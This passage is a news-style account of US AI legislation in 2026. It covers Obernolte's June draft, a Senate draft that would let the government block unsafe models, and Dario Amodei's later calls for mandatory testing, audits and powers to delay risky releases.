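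The FRONTIER Act grew out of a June discussion draft. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* describes a June draft from Obernolte, apparently the same one. It would have put CAISI in charge of oversight and increased its annual budget tenfold by giving it $300 million over three years. The transparency and audit rules would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. In September, senators were working on a separate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

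Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since asked for stronger rules. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported on 1 December that his proposals had been poorly received outside the company. Six days later, the Chinese news site Ifeng (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Amodei Will Personally Push for US AI Guardrails*, reported his answer to critics of the leaked bill. He conceded that Anthropic should not have presented the text as if it were a complete bill and that its limits on state law were too broad. He now said federal rules should mainly set a minimum that states could exceed.

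Amodei also said that Anthropic would support mandatory testing and audits, employee-like access for evaluators, waiting periods to slow AI that improves itself, and powers to delay or block a dangerous release. He was asking the government to require of every developer the kind of delay that Anthropic had stopped promising unconditionally ten months earlier.
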